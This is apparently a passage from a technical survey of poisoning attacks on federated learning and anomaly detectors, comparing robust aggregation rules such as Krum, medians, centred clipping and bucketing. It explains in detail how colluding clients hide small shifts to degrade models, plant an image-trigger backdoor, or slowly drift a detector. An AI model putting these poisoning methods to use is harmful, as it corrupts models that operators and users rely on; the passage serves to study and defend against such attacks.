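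An update can also look ordinary in every coordinate and still stand out as a whole. To catch such updates, filters find the direction in which the updates vary most. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) introduced a filter that removes a fixed share of the updates, those furthest out along that direction. With 20% of clients malicious, the worst loss of accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs was 6.1 percentage points with this filter, compared with 36.8 under the best earlier rule.

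Their guarantee applies only if the malicious and honest means are more than σ√(6/ε) apart, or about 5.5σ when ε is 0.2. Poisoned updates closer than this may get through, but they can shift the average by at most ε times the distance between the means, or about 1.1σ. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, an attack designed to get past the filter did so only by staying close to the honest mean.

The aggregate can be biased even when the server removes every malicious value. Suppose 20 of 100 clients send values just above the highest honest one, and the server trims 20 values from each end. This removes all the malicious values, but also the 20 lowest honest ones. If the honest values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the mean of the remaining 60 is about 0.42σ too high.

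### The smallest bias no rule can avoid

The lower bound that Yin's group used for the trimmed mean makes the argument exact. If honest values are normally distributed, a simple formula gives the gap between two possible means that malicious clients can hide.

Suppose the honest mean is either −a or a, and the standard deviation is σ in both cases. Draw the two bell curves on the same axes. The attackers add values wherever the other curve is higher, until the combined distribution has the shape of the upper outline of both curves. The server then receives the same outline whichever mean is true. With a share ε of the clients, the attackers have exactly enough values to do this when

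a = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε)))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a share p of a normal distribution below it. Any server output differs from at least one of the two means by at least a.

| Malicious share | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07σ |
| 10% | 0.14σ |
| 20% | 0.32σ |
| 30% | 0.57σ |
| 40% | 0.97σ |

If the server doesn't know that honest values are normal, attackers can exploit that too, and the unavoidable error may be larger.

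The formula also implies that the best-hidden poison lies an average of a/ε from the honest mean, or 1.6σ when 20% of clients are malicious. About one in nine honest values lies at least that far from the mean.

This poison moves the plain average by ε × a/ε = a. No rule can therefore guarantee better accuracy than averaging against an attacker who wants to stay perfectly hidden, but averaging still fails because attackers don't have to hide.

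Coordinate-wise rules can do worse than this limit because they can make an error of this size in every parameter at once. With enough clients, a filter can avoid that.

### Shifting every parameter by one standard deviation

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed how much damage such shifts can do. The malicious clients know only their own data. They train honestly, compute the mean and standard deviation of each parameter across their results, and all report the mean plus a fixed number z of standard deviations. Because clients in this setting draw their data from the same pool, a few malicious ones can estimate the spread for everyone.

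To measure how large a shift does harm, the team first had every client shift its parameters with no defence in place. On MNIST, a shift of one standard deviation lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 82.4%. On CIFAR-10, the same shift lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 20.9%, and even half a standard deviation lowered it to 28.4%.

In the main CIFAR-10 test, 20% of 51 clients were malicious and shifted their parameters by one standard deviation. The table shows the reported drops in accuracy and a rough calculation of how far each rule's output moves, assuming many clients and normally distributed honest values.

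| Rule | Calculated shift | Reported drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.0σ | 66% |
| Bulyan | 0.86σ | 52% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.51σ | 45% |
| Plain averaging | 0.20σ | 28% |

The drops must be relative to the model's normal accuracy, since a model with 59.6% accuracy cannot lose 66 percentage points. A relative drop of 66% leaves an accuracy of about 20%, almost the same as when every client shifted by one standard deviation. We would expect this similarity if Krum kept choosing a malicious update.

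Averaging did best because it keeps all the honest values, which dilute the false ones. If a fifth of the clients shift their values by σ, the average moves by only 0.2σ. The robust rules discard honest values on the far side that would have balanced the false ones. This test used the variant of the trimmed mean that averages the values nearest the median. The false values pull the median toward themselves, and the rule then keeps all of them because they lie near the new median. The ordinary trimmed mean would move by 0.31σ. Bulyan does worse because its first stage keeps the malicious updates but drops many honest ones, which raises the malicious share from a fifth to about a third before the second stage.

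A server still can't rely on averaging, because a single client can control the average. Baruch and colleagues point out that attackers who don't know the server's rule could use one client to control the average and the rest to make small shifts. The server would then need a robust rule to stop the first client, but that rule would amplify the small shifts from the others.

The same team also used small shifts to plant a backdoor that made the model misread images with a bright square in one corner. The malicious clients, now 24% of the total, aimed to stay within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of marked images under the three robust rules, but on only 7% under averaging. With larger shifts on MNIST, it worked every time even under averaging.

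The paper's formula for how far malicious clients can shift their updates without losing control of the median gives 1.75 standard deviations when 24 of 50 clients are malicious, but only about 0.6 when 12 of 51 are. The main MNIST test used 1.5 standard deviations with 12 malicious clients out of 51, and the attack still worked, so an attacker apparently doesn't need to control the median to do serious damage.

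### Reversing the direction of the update

In 2018, three researchers proposed averaging the values nearest the median. A year later, in *Fall of Empires*, they argued that limiting an aggregation rule's error isn't enough near a minimum, where the gradient is small. The attackers in the paper know every honest update and send the mean of those updates multiplied by a negative number.

Suppose the model in the seven-number example is close to a minimum, and the honest updates are all smaller by 1: −0.2, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.12. If both malicious clients send −0.15, Krum selects −0.15, and the model moves the wrong way. The median falls to 0.0, so training stops. The plain average is still positive, at 0.04.

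The best multiple depends on the rule. Krum ignores distant vectors, so the attackers have to send a short one, but they can send a very long one against the median, which ignores how far away a value is. For the median, *Fall of Empires* proves that when n = 2f + 1 the attackers can bias each parameter by at least σ/√(n − f − 1) on average, which is 0.29σ with 12 malicious clients out of 25. This bound holds for any distribution of honest noise. For normal noise, the bias would be about 1.67σ, because the 12 malicious values make the median the smallest of the 13 honest ones.

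In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, the median failed when 12 clients were malicious, and Krum failed when 11 were. Both numbers are close to the most these rules are supposed to tolerate. With the median, training stalled even when the attackers sent only zeros.

The paper also explains why earlier tests missed the problem. Yin's group used mislabelled digits, which probably produce false values on both sides of the honest ones, so they largely cancel. Blanchard and colleagues tried reversed gradients but made them so large that Krum easily rejected them.

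### Attacks designed for a rule, and attacks that need less knowledge

Fang and colleagues treated the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker finds the false updates that, under a given aggregation rule, push the model furthest against its current direction. They tested attackers who controlled 20 of 100 clients and knew either every client's update or only those of the clients they controlled. The table gives error rates for neural networks trained on MNIST.

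| Rule | No attack | Knowing only their own clients | Knowing all clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% |
| Median | 6% | 28% | 32% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% |

Knowing the honest updates made almost no difference to attacks on Krum. The attacks on the median and the trimmed mean don't quite fit the argument that poisoned updates hide among honest ones, because they place false values just beyond the honest extremes, typically three to four standard deviations out when the attackers have to guess where those extremes are. They work because these two rules hardly respond to how far out a value lies, and discard honest values from the opposite side.

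Shejwalkar and Houmansadr varied whether the attackers knew the honest updates and whether they knew the aggregation rule. Attackers who don't know the rule look for the largest shift that keeps the false update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In the seven-number example, that limit is 1.5. When noise is spread evenly over many parameters, the limit allows a shift of about one standard deviation in each, close to what Baruch's team had used.

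With 20% of clients malicious, these attacks reduced accuracy 1.5 to 60 times as much as the strongest earlier ones. In one CIFAR-10 test where the attackers did not know the honest updates, Fang's attack reduced accuracy by 11.8 percentage points and Baruch's by 30.0. The new attack reduced it by 45.6 points when the attackers knew the server's aggregation rule and by 44.5 when they didn't, so keeping the rule secret would have protected the server very little.

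The attackers in *XFED* know even less. Each malicious client sees only its own data and the shared model from each round, and never communicates with the others. It applies the median and the median absolute deviation to the shared model's changes between rounds to estimate how much honest updates vary. ANTIDOTE had used the same two ideas to defend a detector in 2009. The older aggregation rules lost less accuracy under the attack than several newer ones. On MNIST, the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum lost between 12 and 15 percentage points of accuracy, while the recent defences FLAME and SignGuard lost 79 and 81.

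The effect of poisoned updates that look honest depends heavily on how the clients train. *FedReview* (2024) reports that the attacks by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had little effect in realistic federated training, even when the server simply averaged the updates. Researchers had usually tested these attacks on single gradients or on updates from a few local steps. With longer local training, the permitted shift was too small to cancel honest clients' progress. Mouri and colleagues, however, found that one of the attacks reduced the accuracy of plain averaging on MNIST by 18 percentage points.

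These attacks also choose their poisoned updates separately in each round. *PoisonedFL* (2024) considers this a weakness, because the attacks don't account for how those updates combine across rounds.

### Poison that passes data sanitization

Operators who train a model on a central data set face the same problem when they screen examples instead of updates. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five detectors that discard the most unusual training examples. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the detectors, because most were designed without a defence in mind. They then designed attacks that evaded the detectors and, by adding 3% poisoned examples, raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

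The attackers' method depended on the type of detector. One detector discards examples that are far from their five nearest neighbours. Poisoned examples get past it if they are close together, even if the whole group is far from the honest data, because each has near neighbours. Colluding clients that send identical updates exploit Krum in much the same way. Other detectors measure an example's distance from the average of its class, and a few false examples hardly move that average. For these detectors, the attackers looked for the positions just inside the distance limit where poisoned examples did the most harm.

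In experiments by Koh and colleagues, poisoned data that resembled clean data still changed simple linear classifiers substantially. Sanitization, as they describe it, relies on the assumption that such data will not change the model much. The attackers had considerable advantages, though, because they knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure.

They also list a detector that discards examples lying too far outside the main directions of the data, and cite ANTIDOTE for the idea. For sanitization in general, they cite Cretu and colleagues' 2008 study.

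### What the attack papers cite

Baruch and colleagues wrote that all existing attacks and defences assumed that doing harm required large changes to the parameters. This was roughly true of work on distributed learning, though the attack Bulyan was designed to stop had already made a large change to one parameter while keeping the update's total distance ordinary. It was not true of work on anomaly detectors, where Nelson had shown years earlier how points just inside a detector's limit could move the detector.

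Baruch's team cites no classical robust statistics and no study of anomaly detectors. They cite *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which Nelson co-wrote, but only as an example of planting backdoors. They also cite a 2017 paper by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang on defences against data poisoning, but set it aside because it assumes that the server can read the training data. They seem to have found the weakness independently.

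The other attack papers cite no study of poisoned anomaly detectors. *Fall of Empires* takes its bound on the median from a 1971 statistics paper on the range of ordered values, but doesn't cite Huber. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr cite recent work on robust estimation in many dimensions, including that of Diakonikolas and colleagues, and base their filter on it, but they don't cite the older statistics.

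Fang and colleagues knew the security literature, citing ANTIDOTE, Cretu and colleagues' sanitization and two papers by the Berkeley group on the security of machine learning. One of their defences adapts the Berkeley group's method of rejecting training examples that make a model worse. They saw the poisoning of federated updates as a known problem in a new setting. But they too cite none of the classical work on robust statistics.

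The designers of the defences had less reason to be surprised, because Yin's group had already proved that some bias was unavoidable, though not how much it would damage a neural network. Fang and colleagues also point out that bounds of this kind leave out constants, so an attack can make a model useless without contradicting them.

### Less disagreement leaves less room

Defenders can reply that reducing the disagreement between honest clients reduces the harm, because all these shifts are measured in standard deviations. If the honest updates in the example were half as far from their mean, the poison would be at 1.285 instead of 1.45, and Krum's error would fall from 0.33 to 0.165. Larger batches or momentum could bring the honest updates closer together.

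The original attack provides some evidence for this. Baruch and colleagues suggest that it did less damage on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 because digits are easy to learn, so the clients soon agree on the direction of the gradient and a poisoned update has little room to hide. However, the two tests used different networks, and the team did not vary the disagreement between clients separately.

The reply works only when honest updates differ because clients draw random examples. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also trained on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each client holds one person's writing. Every client used all its data for each gradient, so there was no noise from small batches to reduce. An attacker who knew the honest updates still lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%, despite the filter that had worked well on CIFAR-10. When the attackers didn't know the honest updates,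 accuracy fell by at most 12.7 percentage points. Differences between clients' data can thus hide an attack as well as random noise does. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) uses those differences to measure what attackers can do.

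## Small pushes that add up over many rounds

An attacker that hides among honest clients can do only limited harm in one round, but it can attack again in the next. Repeated attacks had already worked against anomaly detectors, which learn from new data at regular intervals.

### Detectors that retrain on poisoned data

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes an industrial test plant where conditions drifted so far between two recordings that a detector trained on the first was useless on the second. Retraining solved this problem, but it also gives an attacker a chance to poison the detector.

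Rubinstein and colleagues gave the name Boiling Frog to an attack on the PCA detector in which the attacker adds a little chaff in the first week and increases the volume by 5% each week. Each week's detector is trained on the previous week's traffic, which the attacker has already shifted slightly. It therefore tolerates a slightly larger disturbance, which becomes training data for the next detector. After three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of getting a denial-of-service attack past the detector, compared with 24% after a single week of chaff that raised traffic by 10%.

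Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues presented a similar attack in September 2009, in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*. They attacked a network coordinate system, which file-sharing programs use to find nearby computers. Each computer gives itself a position on an imaginary map, so that the distance between two positions predicts the delay between the machines. It adjusts its position using the positions others report, and a filter based on the Mahalanobis distance discards reports that differ too much from recent ones. The attackers reported positions that moved slightly each time, usually by the equivalent of 2 milliseconds of delay.

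When 5% of the computers were malicious, the median error in predicted delays reached 57% after 14 hours, compared with 11% without an attack. An older attack that reported random positions raised the error to only 23%, even with 11% of the computers malicious and no filter. Steps of 5 or 10 milliseconds also got past the filter, and took effect after two hours instead of four.

The idea predates 2009. Chan-Tin and colleagues cite two earlier descriptions of similar attacks, one in Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper on intrusion detection.

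### How far an attacker can move a detector's centre

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculated how fast such an attack progresses against the detector that Nelson had analysed, which accepts any point inside a sphere around the mean of its training data. The attacker does best by placing each point at the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the malicious input that they want the detector to accept later.

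Suppose the detector starts with w training points. If it keeps every point, each new one counts for less than the last, and i malicious points move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/w) radii. If it drops an old point for each new one, every malicious point counts equally, and the centre moves by i/w radii. The table gives the number of malicious points needed to move the centre a given distance when w is 1,000.

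| Distance moved | Detector that never forgets | Detector with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

A detector that never discards old data is much safer, but it adapts ever more slowly to legitimate changes in the data, which defeats the purpose of retraining. Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the stored point nearest to each new one, to keep the data varied. The centre still moved at a steady rate, and faster when the data had more dimensions.

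These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If it supplies only a share ε, honest points pull the centre back. Once the centre has moved by D radii, a malicious point moves it a further 1/w on average, and an honest point moves it back by D/w. The two effects balance when ε = (1 − ε)D, so the centre never moves further on average than

D = ε / (1 − ε)

With 5% of the traffic, an attacker can move the centre by only 0.053 radii, however long it continues.

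This limit holds only if the detector keeps accepting honest points. A displaced detector may reject honest points on the far side, so those points no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore had the operator stop the updates when the false alarm rate exceeded a set maximum. With a maximum of 0.5% and an attacker who sends 15% of the traffic, the limit rises only from 0.176 to 0.182 radii.

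When tested on real web requests and 20 kinds of attack, the formula implied that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. The highest threshold was for an attack on Microsoft's web server. In a simulation, that attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

### A constant bias against noise that averages out

In federated learning, the bias accumulates in the model. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, the model has one parameter, and honest updates have a standard deviation of 1. Each malicious client shifts its update by 0.5 in the same direction every round, which moves the plain average by 0.1. The table shows the total shift and the typical size of the total noise over many rounds.

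| Rounds | One malicious client's shift | One honest client's noise | Shift in the average | Noise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 9 |

The total shift grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, but the total noise grows only with √T, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations does not stand out in a single round. Over 100 rounds, the total shift is five times an honest client's typical total noise, so a server that added up each client's updates could detect it.

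The model moves less than the totals suggest, because the honest gradient pushes it back toward the minimum. Suppose the loss is μθ²/2, where μ is the curvature, so the gradient is μθ and the minimum is at zero. A constant bias b moves θ only until the honest gradient cancels it, at a distance of b/μ from the minimum. With b = 0.1, this distance is 0.1 if μ is 1, but 10 if μ is 0.01.

A detector has no loss to pull its centre back, so if an attacker supplies all its new data, the centre keeps moving for as long as the attack lasts. Honest traffic counters this drift only while the detector still accepts it. In federated learning, honest clients compute their gradients at the displaced model, and with a loss of this shape those gradients grow as the model moves away. The detector's test also moves with its centre, whereas a median or Krum compares only the current updates, so earlier poisoned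 updates don't change what it accepts. Neural networks are less well protected than this example because a displaced model may settle near a worse minimum.

### Why rules without memory cannot converge

In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved that a server cannot eliminate all error if it evaluates each round without using information from earlier ones. Their proof compares two situations that such a server cannot distinguish. It uses rare large values instead of small constant shifts, but the server can recognise either attack only by following individual clients across rounds.

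Suppose there are 600 clients, of which up to 60 may be malicious. In the first situation, all are honest. In each round, each client sends the gradient μθ with probability 59/60 and μθ − 7.75σ otherwise, so its noise has a standard deviation of about σ. The average gradient is μθ − 0.13σ, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0.13σ/μ.

In the second situation, every honest client always sends μθ, and the minimum is at zero. The malicious clients imitate the first situation by sending about ten of the lower values in each round. More than 60 such values would practically never occur by chance in one round, so there are always enough malicious clients to do this.

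The server receives the same collection of numbers in both situations. Its final θ must therefore miss one of the two minima by at least 0.065σ/μ, and more rounds don't help. In general, the loss stays above its minimum by an amount of order

(f/n)σ²/μ

The paper describes this as divergence, but for any fixed curvature μ, the theorem proves only that an error remains. The error grows without bound as μ approaches zero.

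The two situations differ only in which clients send the lower value. In the first, each of the 600 honest clients would send it about 17 times over 1,000 rounds. In the second, 60 clients would each send it about 167 times, and the other 540 would never send it.

The theorem covers any method whose result stays the same even if the clients' names are reshuffled every round. This includes the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. It also includes methods that remember only the server's past outputs, because they don't record which client sent which update.

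Karimireddy and colleagues trace the danger of repeated small shifts to the 2019 attacks from Baruch's team and *Fall of Empires*. They cite a survey of robust statistics by Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, but not Boiling Frog, Kloft and Laskov, or Chan-Tin and colleagues. The omission suggests that they worked out the drift problem independently, about a decade after the detector studies.

### Client momentum

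The simplest remedy is for each client to send its momentum (the running average of its gradients) instead of its latest gradient. With β = 0.99, this cuts the standard deviation of honest clients' noise to about a fourteenth but doesn't shrink a constant malicious shift. In the example with 100 clients, a shift of 0.5 goes from half an honest standard deviation to about seven standard deviations.

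Momentum also makes the two situations in the proof distinguishable. If all 600 clients are honest, their momentum vectors scatter around μθ − 0.13σ. In the attack, 540 of the momentum vectors equal μθ and the other 60 lie around 1.3σ lower. These values ignore the movement of θ, which is slow if the learning rate is small. The median of the momentum vectors is close to the correct gradient in both cases, whereas the median of the raw gradients is μθ in both.

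Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with momentum and a suitable aggregation rule, the average squared gradient over T rounds falls at a rate of order

√(σ²(1/n + f/n) / T)

The bound goes to zero as training continues, which no memoryless rule can guarantee. Attackers still slow training: if ten of 100 clients are malicious, the sum in brackets is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so reaching the same bound takes about 11 times as many rounds, ignoring constants. The theorem assumes that all honest clients draw from the same distribution. It also requires a smaller learning rate and heavier momentum as the malicious share rises, because an average over old gradients is useful only if the model has not moved far since they were computed.

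El Mhamdi and colleagues had independently observed the benefit of momentum in experiments, without a proof.

### Clipping around the previous aggregate

Momentum still needs an aggregation rule, and Karimireddy and colleagues proposed one called centred clipping. The server starts from its previous output v and measures how far each client's vector mᵢ lies from it. It shortens any difference longer than a limit τ to length τ, averages the differences, and adds the result to v:

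new v = v + (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

Suppose v is 1.1, τ is 0.5, and the server receives 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 10 and 10. The first five values are honest and differ from v by −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The two tens differ from v by 8.9, which the server shortens to 0.5. The seven differences then average about 0.16, and adding this to v gives an output of 1.26, compared with an honest mean of 1.12. The output would be the same if each 10 were a million.

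Clipping around a past output gives attackers a baseline to move, as they could with a detector. If the clients sent the same seven numbers in every round, v would rise slowly from 1.26 and stop at about 1.32, where the pull of the five honest clients balances the push of the two malicious ones. Kloft and Laskov had calculated this balance. With a malicious share ε of 2/7, ε/(1 − ε) is 0.4, so v stops 0.4 × τ, or 0.2, above the honest mean. Centred clipping has the advantage of shortening distant honest updates instead of rejecting them, so they always keep some pull.

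The rule takes about as little computation as averaging. Karimireddy and colleagues consider it compatible with secure aggregation because the server needs only the sum of the shortened differences. The system would still need a way to ensure that malicious clients shorten their differences.

The proved guarantee is weak. It applies when the malicious share of vectors, f/n, is at most 10%, and it limits the expected squared error to 4,000 × (f/n) × ρ², where ρ² is the average squared distance between two honest vectors. At 10%, the limit is 400ρ². According to the paper, the constants could be improved.

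In the main experiment, 25 clients trained a network on the CIFAR-10 photographs for 100 passes through the data, with 32 images per client in each round. Without momentum, every robust rule, including centred clipping, lost significant accuracy under the attack by Baruch's team. Momentum of 0.9 or 0.99 generally improved all the rules, and centred clipping with momentum nearly matched training without attackers. The paper shows these results only as curves, from as few as two runs each.

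It is also inconsistent about the strength of the attack. The main text gives five malicious clients for the Baruch attack, but the appendix gives 11. The appendix also states a shift of 1.06 standard deviations, which follows from the attack's formula with 11 clients. With five, the formula gives about 0.25.

### Scores kept over the whole run

Alistarh and colleagues had used memory more directly in 2018. Their server keeps two running totals for each client and permanently removes any client whose total strays too far from the median.

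The first total is the sum of all the gradients the client has sent. After T rounds, honest totals differ by an amount of order √T, so the server can set a threshold that grows as √T, up to a logarithmic factor. For 100 clients, 10,000 rounds and a 1% risk of error, the threshold is about 1,840V, where V is the largest possible error in an honest gradient. A client that shifts its gradient by the same amount every round therefore stays within the threshold only if the shift is below about 0.18V. Over a million rounds, the limit falls to about 0.02V.

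A client could evade this test by pushing in one direction for a while and then in the opposite direction, so that its shifts cancel. It could still do harm if it timed each push to move the model away from the minimum. The second total guards against this. In each round, the server adds to it the dot product of the client's gradient and the model's displacement from its starting point.

A malicious client that passes the tests on both totals can stay in the system, but its accumulated effect is small. The effect of a shift in a round is its dot product with the vector from the best model to the current one. That vector is the sum of the fixed vector from the best model to the starting point, which the first total covers, and the displacement since the start, which the second total covers.

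The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/n + (f/n)², up to logarithms and smaller terms. By this formula, ten malicious clients among 100 double the number of rounds. Alistarh and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better. The increase is smaller than the elevenfold increase for momentum partly because they make stronger assumptions. Honest errors must never exceed V, which excludes even normally distributed noise, and the loss must be convex, which excludes neural networks. They reported no experiments.

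Safeguard, a later method by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, extended the approach to neural networks. Karimireddy and colleagues object that permanently removing clients is risky if the server makes a mistake, and that Safeguard's alternative, periodically clearing the list of suspects, depends heavily on the interval the operator chooses. They also found that because Safeguard filters each round using information from the previous one, a client with a clean record can have one arbitrary update accepted before the server removes it. In their test, four of ten clients sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸. One such round wrecked the model under Safeguard, while centred clipping withstood it even without momentum.

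### Clients that take part only once or twice

All of these remedies require clients that take part repeatedly. A few hospitals or banks can join every round and build up a long record, but phones usually cannot. The 8.5 million phones that trained Google's Japanese keyboard model took part in an average of just over two rounds each. Averaging two gradients reduces the noise by a factor of only 1.4, so a shift of half a standard deviation would still be hard to detect.

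Storage is another obstacle for the method of Alistarh and colleagues, because the server must keep a vector of d numbers for every client. At four bytes per number, a model with 10 million parameters requires about 4 gigabytes for 100 clients and 340 terabytes for 8.5 million phones. With momentum, each client stores its own average instead, but a phone that returns after several weeks would be averaging in a gradient from a much older model. The server in Alistarh and colleagues' method must also see each update and know who sent it, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

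The convergence proof by Karimireddy and colleagues assumes that the same clients are malicious throughout. They acknowledge that if a different set can be malicious in each round, the lower bound for memoryless rules applies to every method, including those with memory. They suggest registering participants in advance so that an attacker cannot keep returning under new names. However, registration would not give the server a useful history of phones that take part only once.

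## Honest clients that look like outliers

Momentum averages out the noise in a client's gradients, but not the effect of its data. A phone whose owner writes mostly about fishing sends unusual updates in every round, however many examples it uses. The first aggregation rules did not account for such clients. The Krum preprint treated honest updates as independent draws around one true gradient, and Yin's group assumed that every client drew its examples from the same distribution. Under those assumptions, the server loses little by dropping a distant update, because the other honest updates carry the same information. But in federated learning, that update may hold information that no other client has.

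### Erasing a minority when nobody attacks

The same seven updates, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 10 and 10, could all come from honest clients, two of which have unusual data and send the tens. The plain average of 3.66, which was wrong when the tens were malicious, is then correct. A server that guards against two attackers still gets 1.2 from the median, 1.27 from the trimmed mean and 1.0 from Krum, because it receives the same numbers. This is swamping, the wrongful flagging of good points, and here it happens without any bad points to distort the test.

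The error persists throughout training. Suppose the model has one parameter θ, and each client's loss is half the squared distance between θ and the value that best fits its data. Let those values be the seven numbers. Each client's gradient is θ minus its own value, so the gap between two clients' gradients is the same for every θ. Krum's choice depends only on these gaps, so it selects the same client in every round, and the model ends at that client's own value, 1.0. With the median it ends at 1.2. In both cases, the result is about what it would be without the two unusual clients. If the clients had differed only by chance, Krum would have picked different clients in different rounds, and many of the errors would have cancelled.

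Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, produced the same failure on the MNIST digits with 20 clients and no attackers. They made each digit rarer than the one before it and sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the clients. Averaging gave an accuracy of 98.8%, but the coordinate-wise median gave only 80.4%. When the clients drew their images from a common pool, the median reached 97.7%. According to the paper, the model trained with the median on the sorted images learned only the two or three most common digits. The test images were presumably as unbalanced as the training images, since learning three digits out of ten would otherwise give about 30%. Larger batches would not have helped, because clients with different digits would still have differed as much.

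Krum can also become unstable. On CIFAR-10 photographs with heavily skewed data, Tripathi and colleagues measured a mean accuracy of 26% to 28% for Krum across their attacks, lower than for the coordinate-wise median. They suggest that Krum jumps between groups of similar honest clients, or picks an attacker positioned between the groups.

### The objection that robust rules defeat the purpose

In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected to robust aggregation rules on principle. Operators choose federated learning to learn from people whose data differ. A participant with unusual data can move the averaged model to a different minimum, which Bagdasaryan's team regards as an intended consequence of averaging. A rule that limits updates at odds with the majority takes that ability away. When the team trained its word predictor using median aggregation and no attackers, accuracy fell from 19.3%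 to 16.2%, a loss of about one correct prediction in six.

They also showed that Krum can make a backdoor easier to plant. Honest updates in their experiment scattered widely. If honest updates have length R and point in unrelated directions, any two lie about 1.4R apart, but an update of almost zero length lies only about R from each of them. Its squared distances are half as large, so it gets the lowest score and Krum selects it. An attacker can therefore train a backdoored model that stays very close to the current shared model, and Krum will make it the new shared model unchanged. Under averaging, the attacker would have to exaggerate its update to keep the others from diluting it. In a simulated round with 1,000 participants, an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of them was very likely to have its model chosen. Krum also publishes one participant's model in every round, from which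 others can partly reconstruct that participant's training data.

The objection is more convincing against Krum than against medians. Bagdasaryan's team concedes that medians protect against an attacker who replaces the whole model, which averaging does not. The team also concluded that Byzantine-tolerant methods must assume identically distributed data and a convex loss, but later proofs cover clients with different data and non-convex losses.

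### Copying one honest client

An attacker can exploit the differences between clients without fabricating updates. In an attack that Karimireddy and colleagues call mimic, all the malicious clients pick one honest client and send exact copies of its update every round. The server cannot reject these copies based on their content without also rejecting the honest client's update. The copies give that client extra weight and leave the others under-represented.

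Suppose ten honest clients send 1, ten send −1, and five malicious clients copy one of those sending 1. The honest mean is 0. The average of all 25 updates is 0.2, and a trimmed mean that drops five values from each end gives 0.33. The median and Krum both output 1, because the copies turn an even split into a 15 to 10 majority. Using momentum does not prevent this, because the attackers copy an honest client's momentum vector.

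Karimireddy's team tested the attack on MNIST with equally common digits and five malicious clients out of 25. When the honest clients held different digits, Krum's accuracy fell to 37.3%, while averaging still reached 92.7%. When all the honest clients had similar data, every rule stayed above 90%, because the attack works by amplifying differences between clients. The attack does limited harm to the average because no copy can be further from the honest mean than the most unusual honest client.

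### Bucketing

The same paper proposes a fix, called bucketing, that works with any aggregation rule. In each round the server randomly divides the updates into groups of s, averages within each group, and applies the rule to the group averages. Chen, Su and Xu had also averaged within groups before taking a geometric median, but they did so to reduce noise, whereas bucketing is meant to mix clients with different data.

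If 11 of 20 honest clients send 1 and the other nine send −1, the mean is 0.1 but the median is 1. The server can instead pair the clients at random and take the median of the ten pair averages. A pair with opposite values averages 0, so this median is 0 in 98.5% of possible pairings and 0.5 in the rest.

Averaging honest clients' vectors in groups of s cuts the average squared distance between the resulting vectors by a factor of s. But each malicious client can corrupt its whole group's average, so the malicious share can rise by the same factor. With five attackers among 25 clients, groups of two produce 13 averages, up to five of them bad, so the share can rise from 20% to 38%. The table shows accuracy on MNIST when clients held different digits, without bucketing and with groups of two.

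| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Copying | Copying, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing helped most with the rules that had done badly without it. Centred clipping hardly needed it, probably because distant honest updates still have some influence under that rule. No rule clearly beat the plain average in either test, but no client sent an extreme update in either.

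### Nearest neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* criticises random grouping mainly because it can fail in a particular round. Its alternative, nearest neighbour mixing, is deterministic because the server averages each update with its nearest neighbours instead of random partners.

With the same 20 clients, a server that guards against four attackers replaces each update with the average of the 16 updates nearest to it, including itself. A client that sent 1 gets the average of 11 ones and five minus ones, which is 0.375. A client that sent −1 gets −0.125. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 2 to 0.5, and the median falls from 1 to 0.375. Most random pairings would bring the median closer to the mean of 0.1, but this method gives the same result every time.

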